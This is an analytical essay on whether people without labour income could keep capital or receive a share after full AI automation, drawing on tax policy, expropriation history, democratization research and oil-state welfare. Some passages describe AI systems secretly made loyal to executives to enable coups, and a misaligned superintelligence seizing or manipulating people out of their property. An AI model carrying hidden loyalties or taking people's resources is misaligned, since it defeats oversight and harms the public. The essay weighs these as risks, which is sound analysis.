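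Growiec and colleagues favour grants of shares, which they call universal basic capital, and basic incomes funded by capital taxes. Shares keep up with the economy automatically. A basic income does so only if the law links it to capital income, and owners would have good reason to lobby against that link. A public wealth fund could also hold the shares on everyone's behalf. This would prevent people from selling their shares too cheaply, but whoever controls the government would also control the fund, and could more easily cut people off quietly than if they held the shares in their own names.

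The ranking of policies has limited relevance to the abundance argument, because the model measures how far people's incomes spread around the average and can't be used to tell whether anyone is hungry. A fixed payment of $30,000 would barely affect inequality in an economy that had grown a thousandfold, but it would still buy food and housing.

Even the tax on AI software, which comes last in the comparison, might be enough. Suppose software's share of income fell to 0.1 percent while the rich country's output grew a thousandfold. Software would then earn $90,000 per person, as much as the whole economy produced per person before the growth. A one-third tax on those earnings would pay everyone $30,000. The tax would fail only if software's share shrank much faster than the economy grew.

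### Why capital is hard to tax

A tax raises revenue only if the thing it applies to stays in the country. Suppose investors can earn 10 percent a year after tax in many countries. If one country takes half of all profits, a project there has to earn 20 percent before tax to compete. Investors will build anything less profitable somewhere else, and the country will lose both the project and the revenue.

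Some factories stay in high-tax countries because their workers and suppliers are there. Full automation would weaken that reason to stay, since robots can work anywhere with power and materials. Without international cooperation, Growiec and colleagues expect companies to use tax havens and to shift profits between countries on paper.

The risk that owners will move capital abroad to avoid tax is a much bigger obstacle to equality than to a basic living. If a country took 1 percent of profits, a project would need to earn only 10.1 percent before tax to return 10 percent after it, and few owners would move a data centre to avoid that. With a 44 percent tax, the project would need to earn 17.9 percent. Countries with plenty of capital could therefore support their own people with a low tax, even if none of their neighbours cooperated.

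A country with few or no data centres or robot factories would raise little by taxing them, even at a high rate, so its people would need shares in foreign companies or payments from abroad. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova proposes a global dividend system to share the wealth from AI. No government could carry this out alone. The Windfall Trust, where Yelizarova is a founding researcher, published the proposal.

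Governments can also tax things that are hard to move. Land is the clearest case, because its owner can't take it abroad and a tax on it doesn't reduce the supply. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan that would require large companies to contribute shares to a public fund according to their sales in a country, so moving the head office wouldn't reduce their contribution. An advantage of permits is that companies must pay for them before they build. But a country that sold permits cheaply could attract builders from other countries, which is one reason Plan A needs the United States and China to agree on the limits.

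### What existed by late 2026

As of September 2026, no country had made a universal basic income permanent, according to Growiec and colleagues. Trials had generally improved people's wellbeing and financial security without greatly reducing how much they worked. These results are encouraging, but the trials took place where most people still had wages, and the payments were often funded with outside money. The trials therefore can't show whether a country could fund the payments by taxing machines.

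A US law of July 2025 gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 through 2028, to be invested in a fund of American shares. By the child's eighteenth birthday, the money would grow to about $2,400 at a 5 percent return, or almost $1.5 million at the 50 percent return that full automation might bring. Anyone born outside those years gets no grant. The wealth tax and data centre tax that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposes would apply to much more of the country's capital, but Congress had passed neither by late 2026.

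When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received a stake of about 26 percent in the company. If OpenAI came to own even a small part of a vastly larger economy, that stake could pay for a great deal. But the foundation's directors decide how to spend the money, and the public has no legal right to a payment from it.

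## The view that owners would be dispossessed too

OpenAI's foundation owns its stake only as long as a government enforces the claim. Anyone who hopes to live on capital after full automation depends on the same enforcement. Some writers expect governments, or whoever replaces them, to stop enforcing these claims. They think this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly, because other people could still take the owners' property.

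### Shareholders between the machines and the state

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti pictures the economy of 2036 as a pyramid. AI systems and robots at the bottom do all the work. The state at the top has a monopoly on violence and can change what counts as property. People who own shares in the companies that took over the economy form a very thin layer in between. A few of them may still be chief executives, but only ceremonially.

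Borretti asks what purpose the owners would serve. The old aristocracy supplied army officers, and today's owners invest money and run companies, but machines would do all of that too. A government that wanted something built could instruct the machines directly. The owners would have only documents entitling them to profits and no way to defend those claims, since a state that keeps fighter jets away from companies would be unlikely to let them have autonomous weapons. The rest of the population already dislikes billionaires and would have little reason to help them.

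Borretti expects owners to lose their companies in a war for survival. The government wants factories and planes, the owners sue, and the government arrests them and takes their shares. By the next day, generals and members of Congress sit on the board of a weapons company, and the AI that runs it continues making missiles. The former owners would not necessarily starve, because Borretti's state taxes the automated economy and pays welfare to the unemployed. They might receive the same benefits as former workers.

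### Why robbing owners usually costs a government

Countries that respect property tend to do better than countries that seize it. Borretti argues that this is true only because people create the wealth, and they work less if they expect to lose it. He compares obedient AIs to bees, which keep working after the state takes the honey.

The economist Christensen (2010) explains in *Democracy and Expropriations* why governments hold back from seizing foreign companies' factories. After a seizure, the company can withdraw the managers who knew how to run the factory, and other investors will stay away. The government gains only if the immediate profit is worth more than what it loses later.

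Suppose a factory makes a profit of $100 million a year and the government taxes that profit at 30 percent. If the government seizes the factory, it gets all of one year's profit, but then the managers are gone and production stops. If obedient machines run the factory, production continues after the seizure. The table shows what the government collects in each case.

| | Over 3 years | Over 10 years |
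|---|---|---|
| Taxes the factory and leaves it alone | $90 million | $300 million |
| Seizes it, and production stops after a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Seizes it, and machines keep it running | $300 million | $1 billion |

When the factory needs its managers, seizing it is profitable for a ruler who will be gone in three years but not for one who expects to last ten. Christensen therefore thinks elections can make property less safe by shortening a president's time in office, although they also let voters punish a bad decision. His model predicts that where political competition is weak, a little more of it increases the risk of expropriation, and that the risk falls only once competition is strong. Data on seizures in seven mineral industries, in 27 developing countries between 1960 and 2002, largely fit these predictions. But if machines can keep the factory running without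 its managers, seizure becomes more profitable for every ruler, however long they expect to stay.

Christensen studied mines and oil wells because they are close to ideal targets for seizure. The owner has already paid for them, nobody can move the ore, most countries can learn to run them, and copper sells for the same price whoever owns it. A fully automated data centre would have most of these features. The big difference is that ore stays valuable for decades, while chips become obsolete in a few years. A government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips, and the most advanced ones currently come from Taiwan, where factories make them with Dutch machines.

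Foreign governments could therefore retaliate by refusing to sell. The US has already used such restrictions. In June 2026 its Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models and then lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The policy writer Leicht says in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the controls effectively cut off the whole world from Claude Fable 5, then the leading model.

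Domestic investors could react too. In the example, seizing the automated factory brings in an extra $70 million a year. If the seizure deterred investors from building three similar factories, the government would lose $90 million a year in taxes, more than it gained. AI developers have even more leverage for now, because the best researchers might resign if a government took the developers' shares.

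All of this leverage is temporary. A government that can order machines to design chips and build factories doesn't need investors or researchers, and if it also controls enough minerals and energy, it doesn't need foreign suppliers. A government that expected to reach that point in two years would have good reason to leave owners alone until then. So Borretti is probably right about a large country after full automation. His argument is much weaker for a small country, which might always have to import something, and for any country during the transition.

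### Whose orders the machines would follow

The argument also depends on whom the machines obey. Borretti's AIs work for whoever the government database lists as the owner. An AI loyal to its original owner might refuse to work for a new one, or might wreck the factory. An AI trained to follow the law would resist an illegal seizure but cooperate with one that a legislature had authorized and the courts had upheld. Owners would be safest with AIs loyal to them personally, but governments would have a clear reason to ban those.

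AI systems loyal to particular people could also let a small group take over the state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought point out that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. A leader with enough AI soldiers and officials would not need that cooperation. Heads of government might openly insist on AI systems that obeyed only them. A company's executives might secretly make the systems they sold to the army loyal to themselves, and the generals might not find out until the day of the coup. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that was far better than any other at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

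A group that seized power like this would threaten other owners as well as voters. It would know better than anyone what a rival AI company could do, so it would probably shut down its competitors, making their shares worthless. If five companies were equally likely to win, someone who invested everything in one would have an 80 percent chance of choosing a loser. Spreading the money across all five would guarantee a stake in the winner, but that stake would be worth something only if the group in power chose to honour it. The fear of being dispossessed next, which Assadi relies on to protect property, would not restrain a group with no rivals left.

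This outcome requires one group to get far enough ahead to suppress the others before anyone stops it. Leads in AI have so far been short, and no AI company could currently resist a few dozen armed police. Davidson and colleagues propose making a takeover harder by training AIs to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These measures would also protect shareholders, but only against people who seize power illegally.

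### Sulla's lists and the Roman Senate

In Rome, for example, a winning faction turned on the rich. After winning a civil war in 82 BC, the general Sulla posted lists of enemies, whom anyone could kill for a reward, and auctioned off their property. The ancient historian Appian counts about 40 senators and 1,600 equestrians, the next richest class, among the condemned. Plutarch tells of Quintus Aurelius, who had kept out of politics but found his own name on a list in the Forum. He said that his estate at Alba was hunting him down, and someone killed him before he had gone far.

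Visible wealth put many rich people in danger, but not all of them. Marcus Crassus bought condemned men's estates cheaply and became one of the richest people in Rome. Sulla roughly doubled the size of the Senate and increased its powers. His victory ruined many wealthy families but left the wealthy as a class stronger than before.

A longer version of the Roman story fits the AI debate more closely. Senators bought up land and worked it with slaves, and small farmers who could not compete became indebted tenants. Around AD 300 the emperors Diocletian and Constantine tied many tenants to the land, which created something like a permanent underclass. But power then passed from the senators to the soldiers who protected the system, many of them recruited from Germanic peoples, and by the eighth century the old senatorial order no longer ruled anywhere in the West. In this analogy, the senators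 represent today's owners of capital and the soldiers represent AI systems.

Historians would question much of this. Archaeologists have found many small farms in parts of Italy where ancient writers described little but slave estates. The laws that tied tenants to the land served largely to collect taxes, and many historians doubt that medieval serfdom grew directly out of them. In much of western Europe, peasants seem to have become more independent after the empire fell, because their landlords were weaker. The Roman underclass was therefore less permanent than the analogy requires.

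The senators also kept their wealth long after they lost their military power. Emperors largely stopped giving them army commands in the 260s. About 150 years later, according to the historian Olympiodorus, the richest families in Rome still drew 4,000 pounds of gold a year from their estates. After the empire fell, some of their descendants in Gaul became powerful bishops.

This is a much better record than Borretti's argument suggests for rich people without an army. But senators were useful because they governed provinces, helped collect taxes and kept order on their estates, and the later Germanic kings needed educated administrators. Rentiers after full automation could offer none of this, so the senators' long survival should not reassure them much.

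### When modern governments expropriate

Most modern research on expropriation concerns foreign companies in developing countries. The business historians Bucheli and Decker connect the big waves of expropriation in the 1920s and 1930s and in the 1960s and 1970s with governments' political alliances. Seizures became less common after the 1970s, then increased from the mid-1990s. They were most common in mining and oil, and their timing followed changes in mineral prices. Governments were less likely to seize companies during economic crises, when they most needed foreign money, or while borrowing from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank.

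This pattern supports Borretti's central point. Governments take things that keep producing without their owners, and hold back when they need outsiders. Russia treated a domestic owner similarly. In 2003 it arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and over the next few years broke up his oil company, Yukos. Most of the company went to the state oil firm, Rosneft, and the oil kept flowing. A tribunal in The Hague later awarded Yukos's main shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has not paid.

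Dictators may also seize property to stay in power. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, found that expropriation helped Latin American autocrats survive in office. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015) examines one case, the military government that broke up Peru's great estates after 1968. A ruler who attacks a powerful old elite proves to his own supporters that he is loyal to them, and can use the proceeds to calm the poor.

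Full automation would make it easy to seize property, but it would also weaken these motives for doing so. A ruler with an army of obedient robots would have no officers to impress and no need to buy off peasants, who couldn't revolt. Such a ruler might leave rentiers alone because they were harmless, at least until a war or an expensive project made their property worth taking.

Living under such a ruler would still be risky. *Personalist Property* (2023) compares autocracies in which the leader died of an illness or had an accident, so nobody had chosen when power would change hands. The risk of expropriation rose after the change, but only if the departing leader had ruled personally rather than through institutions. This suggests investors had been relying on one person's word. Someone who wanted to live on dividends for a thousand years would also need the goodwill of every later ruler.

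### What democracies have done in wartime

Rich democracies have seldom seized foreign companies outright, and even in major wars they have usually done much less than Borretti describes. In 1944 American soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied the government in a labour dispute, but its owners got the company back after the war. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but he returned them after the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them.

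The abolition of slavery is the main exception. In 1865, at the end of a war that threatened the country's existence, the United States freed about four million people and paid almost nothing to the slaveholders. Slaveholders had dominated national politics for decades, and enslaved people had made up an enormous part of their wealth. The case differs from any seizure of shares because nobody could have a just claim to own a person, and because the slaveholders' states had rebelled. But it shows that a democracy at war can wipe out the main asset of a very powerful class.

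In the milder cases, the people who protected owners could have acted differently. Truman obeyed the Court, but if he had defied it, he would have had to consider how soldiers, officials and voters would respond. The mills were also useless unless steelworkers cooperated. A president whose mills, army and civil service all ran on obedient AI could ignore a court much more easily, unless the AIs had instructions to follow its rulings.

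### Whether owners could defend themselves through politics

An obvious reply to Borretti is that rich people already have too much influence over the state for it to dispossess them. He calls this the crux of the disagreement and says he probably can't settle it in one post, but he thinks the rich have much less political power than people assume.

Some evidence supports the other side. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the views of affluent people and organized interest groups helped predict what the government did, while the views of average citizens added almost nothing to the prediction. Critics reply that affluent and average Americans want the same thing on most questions, so the study may exaggerate the difference in their influence.

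The rich get much of their influence today by paying for things that other people need. Politicians want campaign money because they have to win votes, and officials may hope for well-paid jobs in industry. If elections no longer decided anything and companies no longer hired people, these payments would buy much less. A government that could take a billionaire's money would have little reason to do favours in exchange for it. Influence would be more useful before full automation, when owners could still use it to write protections into the law and into the instructions that AI systems follow.

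Divisions within the state may be a better defence. If a legislature, courts and an army each controlled their own AI systems, no single leader could be sure that an order to seize assets would succeed. Rival countries could also accept whatever capital people could still move. These checks would not depend on sympathy for rentiers, but they would work only as long as these powers remained independent of one another.

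Some writers expect owners to lose their property sooner, while ordinary people still have power. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) predicts that a revolt, an election or a coup would come before anyone had a robot army. Leicht points out that the American government could tax or expropriate the AI labs today, and expects companies and moderate politicians to offer concessions to prevent anything so drastic. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), opposition to billionaires has become an organizing principle of the Democratic Party.

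### Public stakes and forced sales in 2026

AI executives have been discussing nationalization openly. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Alex Karp, CEO of the software company Palantir, expects nationalization if Silicon Valley takes white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI, said he had thought about it but that it did not seem very likely as things were going.

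So far the American government has mostly bought or discussed stakes. It took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the stake's value grew from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, according to Dolan's Reuters column *Automatic for the people?*. President Trump later said he should have asked for more. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to hold 50 percent of each big AI company, and Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to PYMNTS.

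Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies. He argues that nationalization usually starts with stakes, subsidies, export controls and vetoes on security grounds, and that by this standard it has already begun. Many such measures leave owners with most of their wealth. If the government took half of every share without paying, someone who needed $40,000 of capital to live on would need $80,000. The loss would ruin some people with modest savings but no billionaires. If the seized shares went into a public fund that paid dividends to everyone, many small owners would gain more than they lost.

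The US government could also force owners to sell. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the Constitution lets it take almost any private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". For a company with 100 million shares at $2 each, the compensation would be roughly $200 million. Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public, but Porcaro thinks the government might be able to gain control for far less.

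Fair compensation would protect owners only if they had something else to invest in. At a 50 percent return, $40,000 could support someone on $20,000 a year forever. If the government bought up all the capital and paid in cash, the same $40,000 would last two years.

Small shareholders would probably be safer than billionaires as long as elections still mattered. Share ownership is so concentrated that a government could take most of the value while angering very few voters. If votes no longer counted, the government would no longer have this reason to spare small shareholders.

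## Whether people with no bargaining power would be given a share

People who own nothing would need the government to pay for their food and housing, even though after full automation it would no longer need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If output grew a hundredfold, a very small tax would cover this. But whoever held power would have to want to collect the tax. The history of voting gives some evidence about what makes powerful people share.

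### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who ran most Western states gave the vote to poorer men, who could then use it to tax them. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich men did this mainly to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced electoral reform in 1831, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

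Elites could have offered poor people money instead of the vote and kept their power. But poor people can threaten a revolt only in some years, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and the rich have little reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. A vote is still useful in quiet years because it lets poor people set taxes themselves.

Suppose a worker gets $10,000 a year, or $16,000 with redistribution. A successful revolt would destroy some wealth but leave each worker with $14,000 a year from then on. The table uses these invented numbers to show what workers can expect in an average year.

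| Chance that a revolt is possible in a given year | Elite pays only when threatened | Workers revolt | Workers get the vote | Elite's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $15,400 | $14,000 | $16,000 | Pay when threatened and keep power |
| 10% | $10,600 | $14,000 | $16,000 | Extend the vote |
| 0% | $10,000 | Impossible | $16,000 | Give nothing |

If revolts are possible only one year in ten, occasional payments are worth less to workers than a revolt, so the elite has to offer the vote. If revolts are possible nine years in ten, the payments come so regularly that workers can rely on them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's strongest workers' movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. Under full automation, strikes would not stop any work and robot soldiers could put down any revolt, so every country would be in the bottom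 row.

British history fits the model fairly well. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867, when many working-class men got the vote, to almost 19 percent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. But the First World War also raised taxes, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the change came from the vote.

Von Knebel (2026) reviews research on democracy and automation in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratization. Countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic, and well-armed Libyans still needed NATO air power to remove Muammar al-Qaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger from strikes and riots. Von Knebel puts more weight on governments' need for mass armies and educated workers. That explanation is no more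 reassuring, because full automation would end both needs.

The history of women's suffrage is more encouraging. British women won the vote in 1918 and 1928 without posing a serious threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this mostly to changing values, and point out that women's votes did little to move money from rich to poor. Values might therefore be enough to secure a stipend that cost the rich almost nothing, even if not an equal share.

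The model also assumes that elites can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by saying that it is hard to exclude people who have already formed political parties. But a French law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and a coup followed the next year. The model explains why people without leverage would not be given the vote, but most people in rich countries already have it and need to know whether they could keep it.

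### Whether democracy would outlast the need for workers

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that widespread automation would probably be bad for democracy. He starts with why industrialization made democracy less frightening to the rich. Voters could simply divide up an aristocrat's land, but dividing up a car factory is harder and would probably disrupt production, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from public schools, because they needed educated workers. At the same time, crowded cities and mass armies made it more dangerous for the rich to refuse democracy.

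Full automation would reverse both changes. Schools would no longer make factories more productive, and a huge class of people living on welfare might vote for much larger payments. That would give owners more reason to cancel elections, and they would also have less to fear from doing so. Garfinkel adds that states have existed for about 5,000 years, while democracy has been common for only about 200. This is a reason to doubt that democracy will last, but not a strong one, since some social changes, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer than two centuries.

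Trammell and Patel also expect full automation to make redistribution simpler, but they see this as good news. Heavy taxes on high earners today can discourage hard work and new businesses. If machines did all the work, that risk would disappear, although taxes on capital would still discourage saving and could drive investment abroad. Voters might also be more willing to tax inherited capital than wages, because it seems less deserved. So as long as democracy lasted, people without capital could probably vote themselves a good income.

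Both arguments could be right. If redistribution does less damage, voters have more reason to demand it, and owners have more reason to stop them from voting. The result would depend on who controlled the police and the army when wages collapsed.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this worry to almost everything that governments and companies do for people. They argue that powerful organizations look after people because those people bring in money or could threaten the organizations' power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. A software company offers free meals because its engineers could leave. But AI that replaced workers would be like an oil field, which can make its owners rich even if most of the population is poor and badly educated. Parents might still want human teachers for their children,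 but the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A government that came to rely on a few AI companies the way these two states rely on oil would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

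The argument works better for schools than for welfare payments. A school is partly an investment in future workers, so a government might close it when it stopped needing workers. But governments also pay pensions to 80-year-olds, which isn't an investment in future workers. The record of oil states offers some evidence on whether a state that doesn't need its people's taxes would let them go hungry.

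### What oil states have done with the money

Governments with similar resource income have done very different things with it. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle controls the money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

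Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that some rulers provided more welfare than others because they feared being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and expanded public services to draw support away from it. To test whether this happened elsewhere, they looked at countries where a mass movement seriously threatened to take over the central government. They compared each one with a weighted mix of countries that had developed similarly before the threat but didn't face one themselves.

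In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after the threat began than the comparison predicted. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal. Threats had no such benefits in oil-poor countries, where governments had less money to spend. Separatist movements, which want to leave a country rather than rule it, brought no consistent improvement either. Governments usually treat them as a military problem.

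The enrolment result depends on only nine oil-rich countries, so a few unusual cases could have affected it a lot. If it is right, it is bad news for people who can't threaten anyone. Oman's later history is less clear, because public services kept improving for decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to last once they exist, partly because cuts would give the government's opponents a cause to rally around. That would matter only if the opponents were still dangerous. When protests broke out in Oman in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 new jobs.

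Many researchers have concluded that natural resources keep countries from becoming democratic, an effect known as the political resource curse. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that most of this work compares different countries over fairly short periods. Some older feature of a country, such as weak courts, could explain both its dependence on oil and its dictatorship. They instead followed changes within each country over a long time, and found that resources did not make democracy less likely. In many versions of their analysis, resources even appeared to help democracy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

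Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* raises the possibility that the curse exists only in some times and places, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. This would make sense, because many governments took over their oil industries in that decade and began collecting profits that had gone to foreign companies. The United States and Canada grew rich partly from natural resources and stayed democratic. Oil money arguably also helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

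Eibl and Hertog describe a different problem with research on welfare in oil states. Suppose a country has an income of $20,000 per person but would have only $5,000 without oil. Many researchers would compare it with other countries with the same income, which may have become rich by educating their workers. The oil state's schools would then look neglected even if oil money had improved them.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that governments always neglect people whose taxes they don't need. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so nobody has yet observed a government that needs no one.

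### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Places that do share their oil money differ in who receives it and how secure the payments are.

| | Who benefits | Who decides | Who gets less or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Residents, through public services and pensions | Parliament | Recent immigrants, who qualify for smaller state pensions |
| Alaska | Residents, through an equal yearly payment | The legislature and governor | Newcomers in their first year, and people serving felony sentences |
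| Gulf monarchies | Mostly citizens, through public jobs, subsidies and free services | The ruler | Migrant workers and stateless residents |

Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil in 1969. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. But no Norwegian owns a share of the fund, and a future parliament could spend the money differently.

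Alaska's constitution protects the savings in the state's oil fund but not the yearly payment to residents. The payment has been so popular that in 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The payment in 2025 was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. Alaska's voters still had power and could not protect a payment they strongly supported, so people without power would need one that is harder to cut.

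The Gulf monarchies show most clearly that a person can receive a share without being useful. In Qatar, citizens are about a tenth of the population, and many hold comfortable government jobs. Migrants do most of the work but have almost no claim on the oil money. This counts against the simplest form of the intelligence curse, because the rulers support the people whose labour they need least.

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies still have some power, because they staff the army and the police, and a ruler who lost their support could lose the throne. Their example therefore doesn't show that people with no power would be safe. They also have little formal control over what they receive. In experiments described in *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021), Qataris showed clear priorities when choosing between different subsidies and kinds of public spending, but their emir doesn't have to follow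 them. Rulers can also change who counts as a citizen. Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

### Whether pensioners are a good comparison

Democracies already support millions of people who produce nothing. Public pensions cost rich countries about 8 percent of their output on average, many times the share that a basic stipend would cost if the economy grew a hundredfold. If governments supported only people who were useful to them, they would have cut pensions long ago.

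Pensioners vote, and most of them spent decades working and paying taxes. Many have working children who would otherwise have to support them. Younger voters also expect to grow old, so voting for pensions is partly in their own interest. Groups that lack some of these advantages tend to receive less.

| Group | Votes | Past work | Working relatives | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired American workers | Yes | Yes | Often | About $2,070 a month on average in 2026 |
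| Disabled Americans with little work history | Yes | Little or none | Often | Up to $994 a month in 2026 from the main federal programme for them |
| Poor people abroad | Not in the donor country | Not in the donor country | Rarely in the donor country | Aid worth 0.33 percent of donors' national income in 2024 |
| People without power after full automation | None that count | Only the first generation | None | Unknown |

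These differences have several causes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of votes or past work. American pensions, for example, depend partly on what workers paid in. The comparison does show that a society can support people without letting them improve their position. Disabled Americans on the programme in the table generally lose their payments if they have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that has not changed since 1989. A stipend with that rule would keep people alive but stop them from acquiring much capital.

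Past work would protect people for only one generation. Someone who lost a job to AI could fairly claim to have helped build the economy that the machines took over, but that person's grandchildren could not make this claim because they would never have had a job.

Foreign aid may be a better guide than pensions, because its recipients have very little power over the countries that give it. Rich countries are not very generous, giving about 0.33 percent of their output. But after hundredfold growth, that share would be about enough for a rich country to pay all its own residents $30,000 a year. Paying everyone on Earth that much would take 2.1 percent of world output. So people could be comfortable even if those in power cared about them no more than rich countries now care about poor foreigners, provided that output grew enough and the money reached them.

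Donors can stop giving aid. The United States dismantled its main aid agency within months in 2025. Donors also give aid partly to win allies and trade, which people with nothing to offer could not provide.

Zvi calls any support for people without leverage charity, including support from a government. Zvi expects that most small groups of humans who kept control would redistribute something while holding on to their power. But Zvi agrees with the economist Paul Novosad that public support for a generous welfare state seems to be shrinking. Zvi thinks true abundance might reverse this, but only up to a point.

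### Whether people could still disrupt things

Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some leverage after their labour became worthless. A group can be powerful because others need its work or because it could do a lot of damage. AI could increase people's power to do damage, for example by helping more of them make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel hope that societies could find a way to give people enough power to demand a say, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. They compare this to office workers going to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit.

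They don't explain what this safer kind of power would be, and it is hard to think of one that a robot police force could not suppress. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that people's share of useful capacity for violence would also fall to zero, which Zvi finds persuasive. The political scientist Carles Boix similarly argues that AI seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people.

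Governments usually respond to separatists with military force, which suggests that even a real threat might not bring people an income. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but giving them a small share can trigger it. A ruler unwilling to share much might therefore share nothing and buy more police robots.

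### Whether political power follows economic power

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier is wary of forecasts that build one assumption on another. Changing any one assumption, he points out in remarks quoted by Zvi, can change the prediction. The pessimistic argument is a chain of this kind, in which people lose their economic value, then their ability to resist, then their political rights, and finally their income. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four happening would be only 41 percent.

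Political and legal power doesn't always have to go to whoever holds the capital. Norway's parliament kept control of the oil money even though the state no longer depended so heavily on taxing workers. Courts and officials often keep applying laws after the groups that won them have weakened. AI systems could do the same if people had instructed them to follow the law while people still had the power to instruct them. Zvi expects massive redistribution if democratic control lasts.

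This is a good reason to doubt that people will lose their influence, but it is less reassuring if they have already lost it, because only the last step in the chain would remain.

In 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed wealth tax and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed public fund both promise American voters a share of the gains from AI. These proposals show that the prospect of automation can create demand for redistribution before most jobs have gone, but they don't show what politicians would offer if votes stopped mattering. They could still make a difference then if they became law soon and gave people capital of their own rather than a yearly payment, which Alaska's experience suggests politicians find easy to cut.

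### Evidence that could settle the question

If wages and the taxes on them shrank while AI companies supplied most of a democracy's revenue, the government would face pressure to cut schools and benefits, according to Drago and Laine's argument. If support instead kept up with the cost of living through several elections, this would suggest votes can protect people whose work has no value, though it would not show what happens to people who can't vote.

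A dictatorship with automated police and soldiers would be a harder test. If it kept supporting its citizens for decades, even though they could neither serve nor threaten it, fear could not be the only reason rulers share. If it cut their support soon after automating its police and soldiers, that would be strong evidence that fear had been the main reason.

The Gulf might provide some evidence sooner, if robots become able to build its towers and clean its hotels. Its governments could then send migrant workers home with nothing, which would fit the pessimistic view, although these workers would have a country to return to. If the governments instead gave the workers pensions, with nothing to gain and nobody forcing them to, that would be some of the best evidence yet that people without bargaining power can still receive a share.

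## Whether AI systems would leave people their wealth and control

Humans, whether emirs, legislators or voters, decide how to share oil money. After full automation, AI systems might make such decisions, and people could lose out to them in several ways. The AIs could take what people own. They could respect people's property rights but build up their own wealth so quickly that people's share of the economy became negligible. Or people could still legally own nearly everything but be unable to understand or change what the AIs did with it.

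Only outright seizure would certainly leave people poor. Someone who owned a tiny share of an enormous economy, or part of a company that no human understood, might still live very well.

### Why a misaligned AI might ignore property

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that AI could kill everyone, argues that a superintelligence with no concern for people would have no reason to leave them anything and could use their land, energy and materials for its own goals. A title deed keeps other people off the land only because police and courts enforce it, so an AI that could defeat the police could ignore the deed. It might not need to break the law, since an AI far better than any person at persuasion and contracts could probably get people to sign their property away.

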